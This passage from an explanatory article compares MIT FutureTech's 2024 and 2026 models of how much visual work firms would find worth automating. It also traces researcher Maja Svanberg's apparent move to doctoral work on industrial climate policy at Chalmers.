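
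The reply depends on the cost of that team, about $159,000 a year. If AI tools can also do most of the integration, or if a firm can buy a subscription instead, the share worth automating would rise further. A baker who photographs the flour may need no engineering at all but still does part of the task, and the all-or-nothing 2024 model leaves out this kind of partial automation. Li and colleagues included such cases in a 2026 model and estimated the share worth automating by single firms at about 11%, lower than the original 23%.

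In their Brookings article, Fleming and Thompson call the remaining work the "last mile". They argue that off-the-shelf models don't remove the need for customization, and that shared platforms would make nearly four times as many vision tasks worth automating. By this reasoning, a general model that millions of customers rent is a shared platform, at least for the tasks it can do without customization. Cheap general models therefore make the 23% figure a poor guide to costs in 2026, but they fit the team's method quite well because they raise the estimate towards 88%.

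Thompson was more confident in January 2024. When MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024) asked whether the model would still hold in 12 months, Thompson said that AI's improvements are "remarkably predictable" and that the model should remain a useful guide unless progress changed course dramatically. The expectation of gradual change has held up better than the specific percentage. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) summarises the newer MIT research as a "rising tide", in which work changes broadly and gradually, without sudden job losses in particular sectors.

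## Posts since 2023 and the continuation of the research at MIT

After graduating in 2023, Svanberg moved home to Stockholm and told the MIT Technology and Policy Program that she hoped to start a PhD eventually. It is unclear what she has done since the joint paper came out. A Swedish university lists a doctoral student with the same name, who is probably the same person.

### The affiliation with MIT

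MIT FutureTech still listed Svanberg as an affiliate researcher in June 2026. Its biography of her also says she is a student at MIT, which she has not been since 2023, so the affiliation may also be out of date. The research brief that Svanberg and colleagues published in March 2024, nine months after her thesis, also describes her as both an affiliate researcher and a technology and policy student. Affiliates of a research group often have their main job elsewhere, so she could hold the title while working in Sweden.

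### A doctoral student at Chalmers

By September 2024, a doctoral student named Maja Svanberg was in Environmental Systems Analysis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The Chalmers staff directory still listed her there in December 2025. By May 2026, the Chalmers research database listed her under Innovation and R&D Management.

The timing fits, since Svanberg was back in Sweden with a master's degree and wanted to do a PhD. The subject also fits. The Chalmers student's one listed publication is about data science and causal methods, and FutureTech lists causal inference among Svanberg's earlier research fields. The student also works on policy for cleaner industry, and Svanberg has a degree in technology policy and once worked for a company that runs electric trucks.

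On the other hand, Maja and Svanberg are both common Swedish names, and Gothenburg is about three hours from Stockholm by train. Chalmers doesn't mention MIT, and FutureTech doesn't mention Chalmers. The Chalmers database also leaves out the MIT papers, but this means little because such databases mostly record work done at the university. The match is likely, but no known CV, author biography or ORCID record (a permanent identifier for researchers) confirms it.

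### Policy for industrial emissions

The Chalmers student works with Hans Hellsmark, Anna Bergek and Daniel Carelli on a project about "mission-driven" policy instruments. The Swedish Energy Agency is funding the project from February 2024 to December 2026. In mission-driven policy, governments usually set a goal, such as a steel industry with no net emissions, and choose instruments to reach it. A carbon tax instead puts a price on emissions and lets firms decide what to change. The project examines how new types of instrument affect the pace and direction of change in industry. It also covers negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than is emitted. A paper mill might do this by burning wood waste and storing the carbon dioxide underground, as long as new trees replace the old ones.

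In *Exploring the use of data science and causal empiricism in transitions research*, Svanberg, Andersson and Hellsmark (2025) reviewed 106 articles that used quantitative methods in transitions research, the study of how industries and technologies shift toward sustainability. Most research in the field is qualitative. The three authors presented their initial results at a conference in Lisbon.

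They distinguished traditional statistics from two newer approaches. Computational social science uses software to analyse large digital collections, such as the text of thousands of patents. Causal empiricism uses research designs that try to separate causes from coincidences. Suppose a government pays some steel plants to cut emissions, and their emissions fall by 20%. The plants applied for the money, so they may have been planning cuts anyway. If emissions fell by 15% at similar plants that narrowly missed out on the money, the payments probably account for only about 5 percentage points of the drop.

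The review found that causal approaches are rare in transitions research and that researchers use computational methods differently from traditional statistics. The shortage of causal studies makes it harder to know whether a new policy instrument works. Some of the shortage may be unavoidable, since a country transforms its steel industry only once and has few plants to compare.

### From all-or-nothing to partial automation

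Svanberg's former colleagues at MIT extended the 2024 research without her. She and her co-authors had modelled only AI systems as capable as the worker, leaving to "other work" the weaker systems that could assist a person. In March 2026, Wensu Li, Martin Fleming, Brian Goehring and Neil Thompson, all from the 2024 team, addressed those weaker systems with Atin Aboutorabi, Harry Lyu and Kaizhi Qian.

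The team reused the 2024 list of 420 vision tasks, the price of cloud computing, much of the cost framework, and the method for estimating how many people at a firm do each job. But firms in the new model can also choose partial automation. In simplified form, the firm tries to minimise

total cost = W × (1 − δ × r) + K

where W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, δ is the share of the task that is visual, r is the share of the visual work that AI takes over, and K is the cost of the AI system. A higher r saves more labor but requires more accuracy, which the scaling law makes ever more expensive.

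In an invented example, a firm spends $2 million on a task that is half visual. A system that does all of the visual work costs $900,000, which brings the total to $1.9 million. A less accurate system that does 80% of the visual work costs $500,000, which brings the total to $1.7 million and makes partial automation the cheapest option.

To estimate r, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a zoologist has to tell eight equally common species apart, three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. An AI system that narrows the eight to two leaves one question, so it has done two thirds of the work. More generally,

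r = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after AI) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty allowed at the end)

and r can't exceed 1.

This step assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. Li and colleagues support it with experiments from the 1950s, which found that people take longer to choose when the answer is more uncertain. In real work, time may not fall in proportion to uncertainty. A zoologist who gets a shortlist of two species still has to look at the whole animal, and may also want to check that the AI was right to exclude the other six. The team also cites an experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate. Partial automation could therefore save less than the model implies.

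### The survey and the task estimates

The accuracy requirements come from a survey of 3,778 people, whom the team calls domain experts. They were US adults with at least two years of work experience who said they were familiar with an occupation, so the term slightly overstates their expertise. The team collected 451 valid responses in a July 2023 trial and 3,327 in the main survey that November, averaging about ten answers per task. It asked respondents for the typical error rate of people who do the task and the error rate of someone who had to guess, "e.g. while blindfolded".

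The 2026 paper's survey may well be the one behind the 2024 paper, or an extension of it, since both used Prolific and asked about acceptable error rates and the cost of collecting pictures. If so, the 2026 paper draws on data from a project that Svanberg led as first author.

The team then used the AI model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate visual decisions each task involves and how many possible answers each decision has. Five researchers reviewed the estimates. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether there is enough oil. Some of the results look doubtful. Airport security screeners watch for dangerous people whose pictures are posted at checkpoints, and the paper gives this task one possible answer per decision, although a decision needs at least two. The task then counts as fully automatable in the model.

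### Why 11% does not replace 23%

Li and colleagues estimate that firms building their own systems would find it worthwhile to automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 2024 estimate of 23%, because the two papers differ in their questions and assumptions.

| | 2024 paper | 2026 paper |
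|---|---|---|
| The firm's options | Automate all or nothing | Automate all, part or nothing |
| Accuracy needed to replace people | That of the worst worker still considered qualified | That of a typical worker |
| Pay counted | The whole vision task | The visual part of the task |
| Systems needed | One per task | One per visual decision |
| Engineering cost over five years | $2.87 million | $3.49 million |
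| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Worth automating by single firms | 23% | 10.8% |
| Worth automating with one system for the whole economy | 88% | 99.6% |

Allowing for partial automation can raise or lower the estimate. In the $2 million example, the 2024 model would have counted all of the visual work as automated, while the new one counts 80% of it. If the more accurate system cost $1.1 million instead of $900,000, the 2024 model would count none of the work and the new one would still count 80%.

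Most of the other changes make automation less attractive to a single firm. AI has to match a typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one, so it must be more accurate to replace people. A truck inspection needs 20 sets of training pictures instead of one. The engineering cost is the 2024 paper's figure, raised by 21.5% for the growth in engineers' pay, with no allowance for tools that might let engineers work faster. Measuring how much each change matters would require running one model on the other's assumptions.

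Higher costs alone can't explain the difference, because they would also have lowered the economy-wide estimate, which rose from 88% to 99.6%. The 2.4% for full automation covers only work for which full automation is the best of three options, while the old 23% covers tasks for which it is better than no automation, so the two figures aren't comparable.

The gap may even disappear when measured against all US pay. Li and colleagues estimate that work accounting for under 4% of all pay would be worth automating if one system served the whole economy. Their figures imply that single firms could profitably automate work accounting for less than about 0.43%, compared with the 2024 estimate of 0.4%.

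In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass reports the figure of under 4% without saying that it assumes deployment across the whole economy. Readers could easily mistake the paper's most optimistic case for its main estimate.

### How sharing a system changes the result

According to the model, more than 99.99% of US firms would not automate any visual work with a system of their own. The few that would are large enough to account for the 10.8%. In their Brookings article, Fleming and Thompson cite research that found that fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies. That category is much broader than custom vision systems, but the gap between the two figures suggests that most firms that use AI buy it instead of building it, so the estimates for shared systems are more relevant to them.

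Those estimates are far higher. If the firms in one narrow industry group share a system, automation becomes worthwhile for 96.7% of visual work, measured by pay. In the model, automation at that scale covers 24% of airport security screeners' working time. Almost all of this is full automation, because most of their visual decisions have only a few possible answers. For zoologists, it covers about 6%, all of it partial, because identifying an animal can mean choosing among about 260 categories, which makes the last few percentage points of accuracy expensive.

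Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Fleming said at MIT's 2026 conference that "partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks", according to Krass. In the model, this is true of single firms, but if one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of the pay for visual work and partial automation for 3.8%. If shared systems become normal, the paper's results suggest that the visual part of a task would be fully automated, while people would still do the rest, such as listening to a truck's engine.

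The economy-wide figure may also be too high because the scaling law behind it can make full automation look too easy for firms with large budgets. To find out how accuracy depends on resources, the team further trained a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted the law to the results. One of its constants normally represents the error that remains however much a firm spends, so it should not be negative, but the team estimated it at about −0.3, with a standard error of 0.17. Taken literally, the formula implies that a firm could build a perfect system at a finite price. Li and colleagues warn against applying the law far outside the conditions they tested. They used at most 1,300 pictures per category, and a system for the whole economy could justify collecting far more.

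Thompson's group has since extended its work to language models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Thompson, Fleming, Li and others used more than 17,000 evaluations by workers to measure AI's performance on over 3,000 tasks. Krass reports that success rates ranged from 47% to 73% across job categories. All the tasks are text-based, so the study's projection for 2029 is only indirect evidence about visual work.
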